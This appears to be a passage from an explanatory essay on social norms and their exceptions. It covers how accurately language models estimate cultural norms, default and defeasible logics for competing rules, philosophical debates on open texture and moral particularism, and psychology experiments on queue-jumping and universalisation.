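The prediction is the same for both societies, so it doesn't show how they differ. Yet within each society it puts the three acts in the right order and correlates with the ratings at more than 0.97. It does so well because talking at a party and arguing at a funeral get very different ratings in both societies, while the two societies rate most acts similarly.

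The real models' estimates reflected some of the differences between societies, but the pattern is similar. Within a single society, the estimates correlated with the survey at 0.83 to 0.87 on average. In Western societies the averages were 0.86 to 0.91, not far below the results for the 555 American scenarios. Correlations of that size explain roughly three-quarters or more of the variation.

The models exaggerated the difference between good and bad behaviour but understated the differences between societies. Within a society, they spread their ratings 33% to 58% more widely than people did, so they were not simply reluctant to give extreme answers. On average, they also rated acts as less acceptable than people did, much as the models in the study by Rai and colleagues predicted too much punishment.

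Their advantage over individuals was smaller too. On average across the 90 societies, GPT-5.4 came closer to the survey average than 46% of respondents did, and Claude Opus 4.6 came closer than 82%. In the society where it did worst, each model beat between 2% and 17% of respondents. Respondents were again giving their own views, so this comparison has the same weakness as the American one.

### Where the models knew more

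The models did much better on some behaviours than on others. For GPT-5, the average correlation across societies was 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. The models were generally more accurate about behaviour that people consider vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may write more about how societies differ on such behaviour. A travel guide might well warn visitors about kissing in public, but is less likely to mention whether people talk on the bus. This explanation is tentative because the grid has only 15 behaviours.

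Errors were also smaller in richer and more developed societies. Those societies tended to have more typical norms and ratings that differed more from one act to another, and both features go with smaller errors. When the researchers allowed for these features, most or all of the link with development disappeared, so the smaller errors don't necessarily show that the models had learned more about those societies.

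The models may have learned more than their answers to the English questions showed. In a smaller test with 16 societies, asking in the local language made the predicted differences between societies larger, removing 22% to 69% of the shortfall. But larger differences were not always more accurate. People in Algeria and Saudi Arabia answered the same Arabic questionnaire differently, and none of the four models reproduced that difference in either English or Arabic.

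Some of the disagreement could come from the survey, because its samples were mostly students and did not represent whole countries. But asking GPT-5 about university students instead of people in general raised its average correlation only from 0.28 to 0.30 across the societies with enough students to compare.

The researchers also tried leaving out the society's name. Three of the models then gave estimates closest to their own estimates for the United States, while those from Claude Opus 4.6 were closest to its estimates for Australia, with the United States second. The estimates were not especially close to Americans' actual survey answers, which ranked between 4th and 24th nearest among the 90 societies, depending on the model. Someone in Riyadh who asks one of these models whether it is all right to flirt at work, but doesn't say where they are, may therefore get an answer based on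 the model's inaccurate estimates of American norms.

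## How one norm gives way to another: the logic of exceptions

A man should keep his distance from a stranger on a park bench, but not if she is crying. People reason like this easily, yet it breaks the rules of ordinary logic. In the late 1970s, computer scientists began designing logics in which one rule can give way to another. Philosophers have since used these logics to explain how reasons compete.

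### Why an ordinary "if" leaves no room for exceptions

Suppose we write the norm as "if she is a stranger, he ought to keep his distance" and the exception as "if she is a stranger in tears, it is not true that he ought to keep his distance". In classical logic, "if A then B" rules out every case in which A is true and B is false, so the first rule covers all strangers, including those in tears. When a stranger cries, the two rules together imply both that he ought to keep his distance and that it is not true that he ought to.

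In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so we could also prove that he ought to steal her handbag. The only way to keep both rules and avoid the contradiction is to conclude that no stranger ever cries.

In classical logic, an "if" statement is true whenever its first half is false. If a man is sitting on a bench, "If he is on the moon, he ought to shout" counts as true because he is not on the moon. In *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence*, Bertram Malle, Paul Bello and Matthias Scheutz consider this kind of "if" a poor format for norms.

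We could repair the first rule by writing "if she is a stranger and is not in tears, he ought to keep his distance". That removes the contradiction, but now the man has to establish that she isn't crying before he can conclude anything. If a hat hides her face, he can't apply the rule. Every further exception gives him another thing to check, whereas real people keep their distance until they notice a reason not to.

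### Reiter's default rule

In 1980, the computer scientist Ray Reiter published a logic built on a different kind of rule, known as a *default*. It has three parts:

(prerequisite : justification) / conclusion

If we know the prerequisite is true and have no evidence that the justification is false, we may draw the conclusion. The name "justification" is misleading, because a justification only has to be consistent with everything else we believe, not proved.

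In a tutorial on default logic, Antoniou uses this format for a rule of German law, under which the state usually expels a foreigner who has committed a crime:

(foreigner and criminal : expel) / expel

A second rule, which has no exceptions, forbids expelling political refugees. An official who knows only about the crime can presume that expulsion is right without first proving that the person isn't a refugee. If the official learns that the person is a refugee, that presumption contradicts the second rule, so the default does not apply.

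The bench case needs three defaults.

| Default | If we know that | and have no evidence that | we conclude that |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | she is a stranger and there is room elsewhere | he has an excuse | he should keep his distance |
| 2 | she is in tears | she wants to be alone | he has an excuse |
| 3 | she is badly hurt | help has arrived | he has an excuse |

The next table adds the facts one at a time, keeping all the earlier ones.

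| New fact | Defaults that apply | Should he keep his distance? |
|---|---|---|
| She is a stranger on an otherwise empty bench | 1 | yes |
| She is in tears | 2 | no longer follows |
| She wants to be left alone | 1 | yes |
| She has cut her hand badly | 3 | no longer follows |

The conclusion changes three times although the rules stay the same. In the second and fourth rows, the defaults only remove the objection to his sitting close. They don't imply that he ought to help her; that would require another rule.

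Applying the rules in the wrong order could lead to the wrong conclusion. In the second row, someone might apply default 1 and conclude that the man should keep his distance before working out that the tears give him an excuse. Reiter avoided this by requiring the consistency check to hold after we have drawn all the conclusions as well as before. A set of conclusions that passes is an *extension*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, Reiter's definition gives no step-by-step way to build an extension, so we have to guess a set and test it. If we guess that the man should keep his distance and has no excuse, the guess fails because default 2 adds an excuse, whereas the set that contains the excuse passes.

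### Two ways to defeat a reason

The philosopher John Pollock divided defeaters into two kinds, a distinction he dates to his work of 1970 and 1974. *Pollock's undercutters and rebutters* defines a *rebutting* defeater as a reason to deny the conclusion, and an *undercutting* defeater as one that attacks the connection between the reason and the conclusion. Pollock's example of undercutting was an object that looks red under a red light. The object's looking red is no longer a reason to think that it is red, although the light doesn't show that it is some other colour.

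Suppose Sam's neighbour tells him to come round any time, so he concludes that he would be welcome on Sunday evening. If he hears that her children are ill, he has a reason to think he wouldn't be welcome, which rebuts his conclusion. If he hears instead that she says this to everybody and never means it, that undercuts his reason for the conclusion. She may still be delighted to see him, but he can't infer it from the invitation.

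If Sam's reason is rebutted, he has a reason on each side and has to decide which is stronger. If it is undercut, he has nothing to weigh and has to go by whatever else he knows, such as how pleased she looked the last time he called.

Philosophers disagree about how undercutting works. Scott Sturgeon has argued that an undercutter works only in combination with a further belief about what the original belief is based on. On his view, Sam would have to think that he expects a welcome *because of* the invitation. *Pollock and Sturgeon on defeaters* (Casullo, 2018) rejects this and defends Pollock's account, though both sides accept that undercutters exist.

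### The more specific rule

When two defaults conflict, the simplest way to choose between them is the *specificity principle*, which favours the rule with the narrower condition. Penguins are a kind of bird, so "penguins don't fly" overrides "birds fly". Similarly, a library may ask visitors to keep quiet but hold a story hour at which children are supposed to join in. Story hour always takes place in the library, so its rule is more specific and overrides the rule about keeping quiet.

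The link between the two conditions can be looser. A doctor's patients are usually strangers, but some are friends, so patients are not a subset of strangers. Strangers shouldn't touch each other, yet doctors may touch their patients. Logicians who accept *weak* specificity still say the rule about patients takes precedence over the rule about strangers, while those who accept only *strong* specificity require one group to fall entirely within the other.

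We can prefer the more specific of two rules only if someone has already stated both. Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023) give an example in *NormBank*, a collection of social norms for AI systems. It is normally fine for a waiter to drink soda, and normally fine to drink soda while working, but a waiter should not drink soda while working.

The rule about working waiters has the narrowest condition, so once we have it, preferring the most specific rule gives the right answer. But we could not have derived the waiter rule from the other two, as a comparison with a programmer shows.

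| Person | May a person in this job drink soda? | May people drink soda while working? | May this person drink soda while working? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiter | yes | yes | no |
| Programmer | yes | yes | yes |

The first two answers are the same in both rows, and the last one differs. Any method that uses only the first two answers, however it combines them, would have to treat the waiter and the programmer alike, so it would get one of them wrong. Adding up penalties also fails, because neither being a waiter nor working carries a penalty.

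The example shows, on a small scale, the same kind of statistical interaction as between behaviours and settings, but with a job in place of a behaviour. So a person or machine can judge each fact correctly on its own and still misjudge the facts in combination.

### Rules about which rule wins

Conflicting norms often can't be ranked by specificity. Suppose Ines works for her sister Carla at a firm where employees call managers by their surnames. Sisters call each other by their first names. Neither group, managers or sisters, contains the other, so neither rule is more specific. In Reiter's logic, the two rules produce two extensions, one in which Ines should use the surname and one in which she should use the first name.

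A *sceptical* reasoner accepts only what follows in every extension, so concludes nothing about the name, while a *credulous* reasoner accepts whatever follows in at least one extension and treats both names as defensible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the credulous approach is especially useful for practical decisions, because it sets out the options for someone who must then choose. Ines is in that position, since she has to call Carla something.

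In *Reasons as Defaults* (2007), the philosopher John Horty offers a way to choose between conflicting norms. He treats reasons as defaults and ranks them by priority. The ranking can itself come from defaults, so people can reason about which norm matters more in the same way as they reason about what to do.

| Default | If | then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Carla is her manager | use the surname |
| 2 | Carla is her sister | use the first name |
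| 3 | they are meeting a client | 1 outranks 2 |
| 4 | everyone present is an old family friend | 2 outranks 1 |
| 5 | 3 and 4 both apply | 4 outranks 3 |

At an ordinary client meeting, default 3 ranks the surname above the first name. If the client is a friend of their parents, defaults 3 and 4 give opposite rankings, and default 5 resolves the conflict in favor of the first name. In principle, someone could dispute default 5 too, and then Ines would need a sixth default.

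Lawyers have long used principles to decide which of two conflicting laws applies. One favours the law from the higher authority, and another favours the more recent law. These principles can themselves conflict, for instance when a new statute contradicts an old constitution, so lawyers also need a view on which principle comes first.

Horty's theory also covers reasons to disregard other reasons. Suppose a woman judges a cake competition that her best friend has entered. Friendship normally gives her a reason to favour her friend, but her role as judge excludes that reason from consideration, as an undercutter would. If the role only outweighed the reason, a close enough friendship could still tip the result.

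*Variable Priorities and Exclusionary Reasons in Input/Output Logic* (2018) compares this theory with two rivals and describes it as broader because it covers both how strong reasons are and which reasons to consider.

Even a complete ranking may not settle what to do. Suppose a family has three rules for when a guest calls, from weakest to strongest:

- The son wants every guest to get cake.
- The father wants nobody to make tea for guests, because the kettle wakes the baby.
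- The grandmother insists that whoever serves cake must also make tea.

One method is to always follow the strongest rule that currently applies. The grandmother's rule doesn't apply until there is cake, so the host first follows the father's rule and makes no tea. The host then follows the son's rule and serves cake without tea, which breaks the grandmother's rule, the strongest of the three.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that logicians disagree about rules with this structure. Gerhard Brewka and Thomas Eiter reject the step-by-step method and, like Horty, favour the answer that here means serving cake and tea. James Delgrande and Torsten Schaub consider such a set of rules incoherent. A tactful host might serve neither, which breaks only the son's rule. *The Logic of Reasons* (2018), which sketches Pollock's and Horty's theories, calls the field "wide open".

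### When the losing norm still leaves something to apologise for

Suppose Rosa has promised to meet a friend at six. If the friend texts to move the meeting to seven, Rosa does nothing wrong by arriving then. If she instead arrives at seven because she stopped to help an injured cyclist, she was right to stop, but she still owes her friend an explanation and probably an apology.

The friend's message cancels Rosa's promise to be there at six, while the cyclist's injury only outweighs it. Reiter's defaults can represent both cases in the same way, by blocking the conclusion that Rosa ought to be there at six. In the three defaults for the bench, the woman's tears likewise block the conclusion that the man ought to stay away. These defaults excuse him without recording that he had a reason to stay away, so they can't explain why he should ask before sitting down.

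Malle and colleagues define a norm conflict as a situation in which every available action violates at least one norm. They say the agent should then choose the action whose violations are least serious, though the norms it breaks still count as violated. Violating a stronger norm is more serious than violating a weaker one.

If leaving the cyclist carries a penalty of 9 and being late a penalty of 3 (both figures are invented), Rosa should stop, but the penalty of 3 remains and represents what she owes her friend. In an algorithm by Daniel Kasenberg and Scheutz that the paper describes, the penalty also grows the longer a violation lasts. Rosa therefore has a reason to hurry once the ambulance has arrived, which she wouldn't have if the promise had lapsed.

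### A houseguest in a video game

*Implementing Injunctive Social Norms Using Defeasible Reasoning* (Blass and Horswill, 2015) describes a working program that uses defeasible norms, which are norms that other norms can override. Joseph Blass and Ian Horswill wanted video game characters to behave believably around other people's property, and they thought earlier games lacked such overrides. Their example is a person who falls down in the street. The norm against touching strangers gives way to the duty to help, which gives way in turn if the person has several bodyguards.

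They wrote their rules in d-Prolog, a programming language that separates strict rules from defeasible ones. A query can return "definitely true", "presumably true", "presumably false", "definitely false" or "can't tell". The main rules about property were these:

- It is presumably rude to use something that belongs to someone else.
- It is definitely not rude if one has permission.
- It is presumably not rude if one needs the thing to survive and is close to dying.

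Characters count as their own property, so the first rule also stops them from using each other.

Blass and Horswill tested the program with a character who visits a friend. In one version, the friend tells her to make herself at home, and the two characters behave identically. In the other, he tells her not to touch anything, and he goes about his day while she wanders around doing almost nothing. Suppose that on a scale from 0 to 100 her food level is 20, her fun level is 10, and 15 is the emergency level. She doesn't eat, because 20 is above 15, and she doesn't watch television, because boredom isn't life-threatening. When her food level falls below 15, she eats until it reaches 50, then goes back to doing nothing.

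The test shows that a few rules with exceptions can produce a recognisable awkward guest, and the program ran fast enough for a game. But it demonstrated only one scenario, with no human judges, and the rules soon go wrong outside it. They check only whether the guest has permission, so a guest whose host had said nothing would starve, just like one whose host had forbidden everything. Real guests assume that they may at least sit on the sofa. Conversely, a guest who has permission to eat could take the last food from a starving host without the program counting it as rude. The guest also could not ask for permission, though Blass and Horswill say this would be easy to add.

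The program also can't distinguish excuses that still call for an apology from those that don't. It treats both permission and starvation as rebuttals, with rules that conclude the act is not rude. But a guest who had permission to eat a burrito owes nothing for it, while one who took it to stay alive should probably replace it.

### What a robot would need to store

Malle and colleagues describe what a robot would need to represent human norms, based on how people seem to represent them, but they do not build a system. They replace "if the context is C, then do A" with a direct relation between an action and a context, and give each relation a number. Zero means the action is prohibited, 0.5 that it is optional and 1 that it is required. "Frowned upon" would lie somewhere between 0 and 0.5. The robot would separately store an estimate of how many people follow the norm.

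They suggest two ways for a robot to find the norms that apply. It could collect enough clues to identify the context, such as a restaurant during the lunch service, and then call up the norms for that context. Or it could let individual features call up their own norms and rely on the right features occurring together. The waiter example is a problem for the second method. If "waiter" and "working" each call up a norm that permits soda, nothing calls up the prohibition for a waiter who is working, so the robot would need to store that combination as a separate feature.

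A robot would also struggle to learn the prohibition by watching, because there is usually nothing to see when people obey one. In a month at a restaurant, it might never see a waiter drink soda on duty, juggle or read a novel, and it couldn't tell that the restaurant forbids only the soda. Partly for this reason, Malle and colleagues recommend a hybrid design, in which engineers give the robot a starting set of norms and it learns more from instruction, observation and people's disapproval.

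People may not agree on what belongs in the starting set. In preliminary research by Malle and colleagues, people named the norms for everyday scenes. The share who mentioned a norm ranged from 94% for the most common to 21% for the eighth most common.

### Where the rules run out

All these systems need priorities, which aren't part of the logic itself. Blass and Horswill ordered their rules by hand, partly to save computing time, and could do so because they had very few. Malle and colleagues would estimate a norm's strength from how many people follow it, how forcefully they demand it and how severely they punish violations. These signs are a reasonable starting point, but they can mislead. As Malle and colleagues point out, people sometimes keep demanding a norm strongly after many have stopped following it.

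Following the more specific rule requires no such estimates, but it can mean following the wrong rule. For example, waiters should answer customers' questions honestly. Suppose a manager adds that when a customer asks about the fish, the waiter must say it came in that morning, although it is three days old. The manager's rule is more specific because it covers only questions about the fish, so the waiter would have to lie.

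In other cases, people find the choice easy but specificity doesn't settle it. A diabetic waiter whose blood sugar drops dangerously during a shift should drink a soda. But the norms "working waiters shouldn't drink soda" and "people with dangerously low blood sugar should have sugar at once" apply to overlapping groups, and neither is a special case of the other.

An exception to one norm has to leave other norms in place. A nurse may come closer to a patient than a stranger should, but still may not read the patient's letters. Some logics treat a case that is exceptional in one respect as exceptional in every respect, and would drop both norms. Logicians call this the *drowning problem*. To avoid it, a system needs a way to determine which norms an exception applies to.

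Some norms depend on many small facts together rather than on a rule with exceptions. Blass and Horswill give the example of knowing someone well enough to use their nickname. No single fact makes the nickname acceptable, but small signs of closeness add up until, at some point, it is.

The most general difficulty is that nobody can write every exception into a rule, which computer scientists call the *qualification problem*. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, John McCarthy's answer was to assume as few abnormalities as our knowledge of a situation allows. The man on the bench can then keep his distance without first checking that the woman isn't choking, about to faint, or related to him.

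This presumption deals with listed exceptions that nobody has reason to suspect, but it doesn't help with exceptions missing from the list. Blass and Horswill expect that covering all human norms would take an enormous number of rules, exceptions and exceptions to exceptions, and philosophers dispute whether any set of principles could be complete.

A missing exception is also hard to notice from inside the system. If the man's rules include no exception for crying, he can see that the woman is crying and still find no evidence against keeping his distance. The fewer exceptions a machine has stored, the more often its consistency check will succeed and the more definite its verdicts will be.

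## How people find exceptions that no rule states

In 1958, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart imagined a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule clearly covers cars, but Hart asked whether it also covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars and aeroplanes. Whoever wrote it may never have thought about roller skates, in which case there is no existing answer to find.

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this feature of language *open texture* in 1945. *The Dynamics of Open Texture* (Kendrick, 2023) defines a word as open-textured if, for at least one thing, neither the way people use the word nor any other fact settles whether it applies. The words in social norms can be just as unclear. For example, mourners shouldn't use their phones at a funeral, but it isn't obvious whether reading the hymns from a phone counts as "using" it.

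Hart held that a rule has a core of clear cases and a *penumbra* of doubtful ones. Pomona College's *Hart on Judicial Interpretation* explains that some legal theorists took the doubtful cases to show that laws can't be rules, which Hart denied. His critic Lon Fuller instead challenged the idea of a core. Fuller imagined a town that bans vehicles from its park but mounts a Second World War military truck on a pedestal there as a memorial. According to Schauer's *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (2008), he used the example to try to show that the words of a rule can never settle a case by themselves. *No Vehicles in the Park* (1999) recounts that lawyers have since added examples involving an ambulance, a pushchair and a wheelchair.

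The truck and the ambulance are both vehicles in the ordinary sense, so a better definition would not help much with them, as it might with roller skates. The park presumably bans vehicles because they can run people over and disturb the quiet, and the truck can do neither. The ambulance can do both, but somebody may die if it has to wait at the gate. Most people would let both in, even if they had never heard of an exception for either.

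Hart also thought that open texture makes legal rules defeasible, or open to exceptions they don't state. Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, calls this a mistake. A court could fine the ambulance driver and leave the council to rewrite the rule. Schauer seems right about law, where officials sometimes have good reasons to stick to the text. But few people treat manners that way. Most wouldn't consider it polite for a dinner guest to avoid interrupting the host when the kitchen is on fire.

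Default logic can represent an exception for the ambulance once somebody has written it down. Philosophers and psychologists have tried to explain how people recognize exceptions that nobody has written down.

### Do principles help?

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) describes a dispute between generalists, who think principles such as "keep your promises" are the best way to understand morality, and particularists, who deny this. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism*, particularists reject that view mainly because principles so often have exceptions, and the exceptions have exceptions too.

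Garrett Cullity and Richard Holton separate two questions that are easy to confuse. One is whether any general principle links a verdict, such as "wrong", to other facts about an act. The other is whether a fact that is a good reason for an act in one situation must be a reason for it in every other situation.

W. D. Ross's view allows exceptions to everyday rules. He thought that keeping a promise is sometimes wrong, but that having promised always counts in favour of keeping it. Jonathan Dancy also accepts exceptions, but he denies that a fact that is a reason in one case must be a reason in every case. Borrowing a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to them. But if the borrower learns that the lender stole the book from a library, Dancy thinks the borrower has no reason to return it to the lender, not even a weak one outweighed by the library's claim.

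Suppose Priya comes back from the hairdresser and her friend Dev jokes, "Did you lose a bet?" She laughs, and the remark is friendly. If Dev said the same thing to a stranger on the bus, it would be an insult.

When Dev teases Priya about her looks, the mockery is part of the warmth, because it shows that they are close enough for her not to take it seriously. A simple version of Ross's view might hold that mocking someone's looks always counts against a remark, so Dev had a reason not to tease her and the warmth outweighed it. He should then feel a little regret, as people do when they break a promise for a good cause, and that seems wrong. But Ross's own list of duties doesn't mention jokes. It includes a duty not to harm people, and he could say that the joke would hurt a stranger but doesn't hurt Priya.

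Dancy's view fits because the same mockery can count for one remark and against another. It is less useful when Dev meets a new colleague who is neither a friend nor quite a stranger. Dancy would tell him to look closely at the case, but Dev might still not know what to look for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* considers a more cautious version of particularism the most defensible. On that version, some principles may be true, but they are crutches that a sensitive person wouldn't need and that could even lead someone astray. If Dev never joked about anyone's appearance, he would offend fewer strangers, but Priya might find him stiff.

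One defense of principles, from Holton, is to add a clause meaning "and that's it." A remark that mocks someone's looks is then wrong if nothing else relevant is true of the case. This principle applies to the remark made to the stranger but not to the one made to Priya, because the friendship is also relevant. The example no longer refutes the principle, but people can't learn from the principle that friendship is relevant and must already know this to apply it.

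Pekka Väyrynen's *A Theory of Hedged Moral Principles* begins with how principles explain what we ought to do. If Anna ought to help Adam because he is very badly off, many philosophers think that some principle about helping the badly off must be part of the reason why. A hedged principle ties a feature to whatever normally makes it matter. For example, mockery might count against a remark when it puts somebody down. Dev's joke doesn't put Priya down, so the objection doesn't apply. If she had been crying about her hair all morning, the joke would put her down, and the objection would apply even though they are still friends. Dev can also check whether a joke would put the new colleague down.

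Another defence is to look for a deeper reason that always counts the same way. For example, respect could always count in favour of a remark, and the joke could show respect to Priya but not to the stranger. I think this is probably true, but "respect" is as open-textured as "vehicle", so Dev still has to work out which remarks show respect to whom.

Particularists and generalists may disagree less about practice than their slogans suggest. Väyrynen says in his overview, *Moral Generalism and Moral Particularism*, that everyday principles may need sharpening to allow for exceptions, such as hurting an attacker in self-defence, and that people commonly expect to find a correct principle close to the everyday one. A particularist can fairly say that this sharpening takes judgment. But a person with a hedged principle knows which facts would change the verdict, which is an advantage in new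 cases.

### Circumstances are not points of view

The joke illustrates context-sensitivity, the claim that the verdict on an act depends only on the circumstances of the act. It does not support the stronger claim of *relativism*, that a verdict is true or false only relative to the standards of whoever is judging.

We can tell context-sensitivity from relativism by changing only the onlooker and keeping Dev, the stranger, the bus and the words the same. Dev's aunt and a tourist, for example, might both know all the facts. If the verdict is merely context-sensitive, they have no reason to disagree, and if they do, at least one of them is mistaken. A relativist can say that both are right, each by their own standards.

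Dependence on circumstances is easy to confuse with relativism, because customs can be among the circumstances. In the survey by Suvilehto and colleagues, the British allowed casual acquaintances less touch than Finns did. A Finn can accept that hugging a British acquaintance is too familiar without giving up any Finnish standard, because the relevant customs are those of the people involved, not those of the person judging. Differences between the norms of 90 societies are therefore compatible with relativism but don't establish it. Dancy is not a relativist. He thinks each case has a right answer but that principles don't supply it.

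The same caution applies to surveys. If 60% of people would let someone skip a queue, that figure measures how many people would allow it, not how right it is. Either group may have noticed something the other missed.

### Who may skip the queue

In *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?*, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) study what people think is right, not what is right. They recruited 407 people online and kept 301 who passed an attention check. Each person read about a queue at a deli, a bathroom or airport security, and judged whether various people could go ahead without waiting. The table shows the share who said yes in 13 of the 25 cases.

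| Queue | Who wants to go first | Said yes |
|---|---|---|
| Deli | a diabetic who urgently needs sugar | 89% |
| Deli | a technician with questions about the oven he has come to fix | 88% |
| Deli | a customer who dropped his soup spoon | 85% |
| Deli | a customer who wants more tap water | 56% |
| Deli | someone very hungry after a 24-hour medical fast | 31% |
| Deli | a customer who wants another soda | 31% |
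| Deli | someone who wants a sandwich | 21% |
| Bathroom | someone about to vomit | 86% |
| Bathroom | someone who may have left a jacket inside | 80% |
| Bathroom | someone who needs the toilet | 25% |
| Airport | a passenger whose flight leaves in 20 minutes | 59% |
| Airport | a passenger who left a jacket at check-in | 50% |
| Airport | a passenger whose flight leaves in three hours | 19% |

These percentages combine two groups reported in the paper's appendix. The fractions there fit about 400 respondents rather than 301, so the sample probably includes people who failed the attention check. That might help explain why a fifth of respondents would let someone jump the queue just to buy a sandwich.

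Neither a plain rule against queue-jumping nor a simple exception to it explains these figures. Under the plain rule, every figure would be near zero. An exception for people who don't want the queue's main service, such as buying food, wouldn't cover the diabetic, who does want food, yet nearly everyone would let the diabetic go first. It would cover a customer with questions about next week's catering order, who isn't buying anything yet, but only 31% would let that customer ask without waiting.

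The purpose of queuing explains some of the pattern. In *When to Make Exceptions*, Jin, Levine and colleagues (2022) suggest that a queue exists to hand things out in an orderly way while treating everyone's claim as equal. The man with the soup has already queued, and he can't eat it without a spoon. The soda is a new purchase, so he would get a second turn ahead of people who haven't had their first, even if serving it took the cashier no longer than serving a glass of water.

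Participants were also less willing to allow an act if they thought it would leave others worse off. They rated how much better or worse off each act would leave the first, middle and last person in the queue, everyone in it together, and the person pushing in.

Awad and colleagues found that the benefit to the queue-jumper had no effect, which seems to conflict with the table. The diabetic and the person who has fasted both want food and neither has waited, yet the diabetic got almost three times as many yeses. The obvious difference is how badly they need the food. The statistical test checked whether, among people who had read the same case, those who saw more benefit to the queue-jumper were more likely to say yes, so it could easily miss the effect of a need that everyone recognised.

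The best predictor of the verdicts was participants' rating of how people at the deli would fare if *everyone in this situation* skipped the queue. Nobody would notice if everyone who dropped a spoon asked for another, but there would be no queue if everyone who wanted a sandwich went to the front. The correlation doesn't prove that people reason this way, because someone who already disapproves may be inclined to predict bad results. Half the participants gave their ratings before their verdicts and half afterwards, and the order made no detectable difference in any of the 25 cases. Awad and colleagues take this to mean that people had already thought about such consequences, but the result would be the same if people had reached their verdicts some other way and the ratings didn't influence them.

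The setting itself may also affect how people judge skipping the line. People were stricter at the airport than at the deli or the bathroom, but the reasons for skipping also differed, so the setting may not explain the difference. The two cases involving a forgotten jacket come closest to sharing a reason, but even they are not identical.

### What if everyone felt free to do it?

Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2020) tested whether people ask this question in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment*. They used *threshold problems*, in which a few people can do something safely but everyone suffers if many do. Overfishing is one example. Not voting is another, since one person who stays home won't change a national election.

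The researchers call the reasoning *universalisation*. A better version of the familiar question "what if everybody did that?" is "what if everybody felt *free* to do that?" Taken literally, the familiar question gives the silly result that it is wrong to become a dentist, because a society made up entirely of dentists would collapse. But most people feel free to become dentists and don't want to, so no harm follows.

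The number of people who would *like* to do something therefore matters, even if they never do it. In the main story, 20 holidaymakers fish in a lake, and a new hook would let each of them catch far more. Nothing bad happens if fewer than three people use it, but the fish die out if more than seven do. John wants to use the hook and knows that nobody else will.

John's fishing hook does no harm in either version of the story. In one version, the others don't want more fish, and 76% of participants thought it was acceptable for him to use the hook. In the other, they would all like to use it but hold back because they are worried about the lake, and only 44% thought so.

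Levine and colleagues express the idea as a formula for the probability that someone accepts the act:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(τ(U(0) − U(n)) + β))

*U*(0) is how well things go for everyone if nobody uses the hook, and *U*(*n*) is how well they go if all *n* interested people use it. *τ* sets how strongly the difference between the two affects the judgment, and *β* sets how strict people are when there is no difference. With invented values of *τ* = 1 and *β* = −1, people would accept using the hook 73% of the time if *U*(*n*) equaled *U*(0), and 12% of the time if *U*(*n*) were 3 lower.

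A second experiment tested whether participants had inferred a norm against the hook just from noticing that the others were holding back. This time, all the others would have been interested in using the hook, but they had committed themselves to traditional fishing and didn't know whether it could harm the lake. When too many hooks would wipe out the fish, 51% of participants accepted John's using one, compared with 93% when no number of hooks could do so. The others behaved the same way in both versions, so a norm inferred from their behaviour can't explain the difference.

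Unfairness is a more serious rival explanation. If the lake has a threshold, John's big catches depend on other people's restraint, and he is taking advantage of them. When a separate group read the version in which everyone wanted the hook, 86% found "if everyone did that, the outcome would be bad" a convincing explanation of why John was wrong, and 56% found unfairness convincing. People could choose both. The two explanations may be similar, since a person who can't allow others the same freedom is claiming a privilege.

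Another experiment tested whose welfare people consider. John, who ran a tour boat and didn't need fish, wanted to use a new motor oil that would ruin the lake if everybody used it. Participants still judged him more harshly when the fishermen wanted to use the oil too, so they weren't considering only whether his plan would harm John himself.

Not everybody universalises. In a further experiment, each participant judged John with 0, 2, 7, 8, 13 and 19 other people interested. Of these participants, 55% always said he could use the hook, 18% always said he couldn't, and only 27% changed their answer with the number. Approval in this last group fell mostly where the number passed the lake's limit. Many people were left out because they failed questions about the story, including half of the 700 in this experiment. Some exclusions are necessary, because a participant who doesn't believe that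 John will be the only one to use the hook may be worrying about real harm. But the people who remain are probably more careful readers than most.

Children aged 4 to 11 showed a weaker version of the pattern. They heard about a boy who wants to take a stone from a path for his collection. In one version no other child would like a stone, and in the other every child would. In the first story they heard, children were more likely to allow it when nobody else was interested. Of the 180 who heard both stories, though, 143 gave the same answer twice, 26 changed their answer in the expected direction, and 11 changed it in the opposite direction.

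In the fishing story, people had to make up a rule where none existed. Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, tested an existing rule by showing participants simulated figures who leave a queue for water. They also simulated what would happen if every figure went straight for the water. Both that outcome and the harm actually done helped predict participants' judgments. *How universal is universalization?* points out that the earlier evidence about rule-breaking comes only from English speakers living in the United States.

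The result of universalising a rule depends on how the rule is worded, an old difficulty that Levine and colleagues acknowledge. John's rule could be "everybody may use the hook", "everybody named John may" or "everybody may on 17 July", and the last two would be harmless. In the deli, the diabetic passes if the rule is for people who urgently need sugar and fails if it is for people who are hungry. The purpose of queuing seems to guide the choice of wording, because it makes urgent need relevant but not someone's name. Universalisation therefore probably can't replace an understanding of what the rule is for.

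### A new rule at summer camp, and an old language model

People have years of practice with queues, so they might give sensible answers about them from memory. Jin and colleagues therefore added a rule that nobody had seen before. A summer camp forbids children to "cannonball", or jump into the pool curled up in a ball. The camp's stated reason is either that the splash ruins nearby paintings or that the noise distracts the children making them.

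The 149 participants had to combine the reason for the rule with the facts of each case. When the camp was worried about splashes, 32% would let a small girl jump if she made a big splash but no loud noise. When it was worried about noise, 70% would let a child jump to escape a bee. The second case differs in having an emergency as well as in the camp's worry, so this pair alone doesn't isolate the effect of the rule's purpose.

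Another set of cases was about damaging a neighbour's property. Only 3% of participants thought a man called Hank could break all his neighbour's windows because a stranger offered him $100. If the stranger would otherwise kill Hank's son, 87% thought Hank could paint over a mural by the neighbour's daughter. Many people would let him paint the neighbour's mailbox blue for a million dollars, especially if he shared the money.

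People may make an exception in the mailbox case because the neighbour would probably agree if Hank could ask. This reason is different from both the rule's purpose and universalisation. Psychologists call this kind of reasoning *virtual bargaining*, and *Contractualist Moral Cognition* groups it with universalisation as a way of working out what people could agree to. Awad and colleagues give the more ordinary example of taking coffee from a colleague's desk, which may be fine if you know they would consent, perhaps because they'll want some of yours one day.

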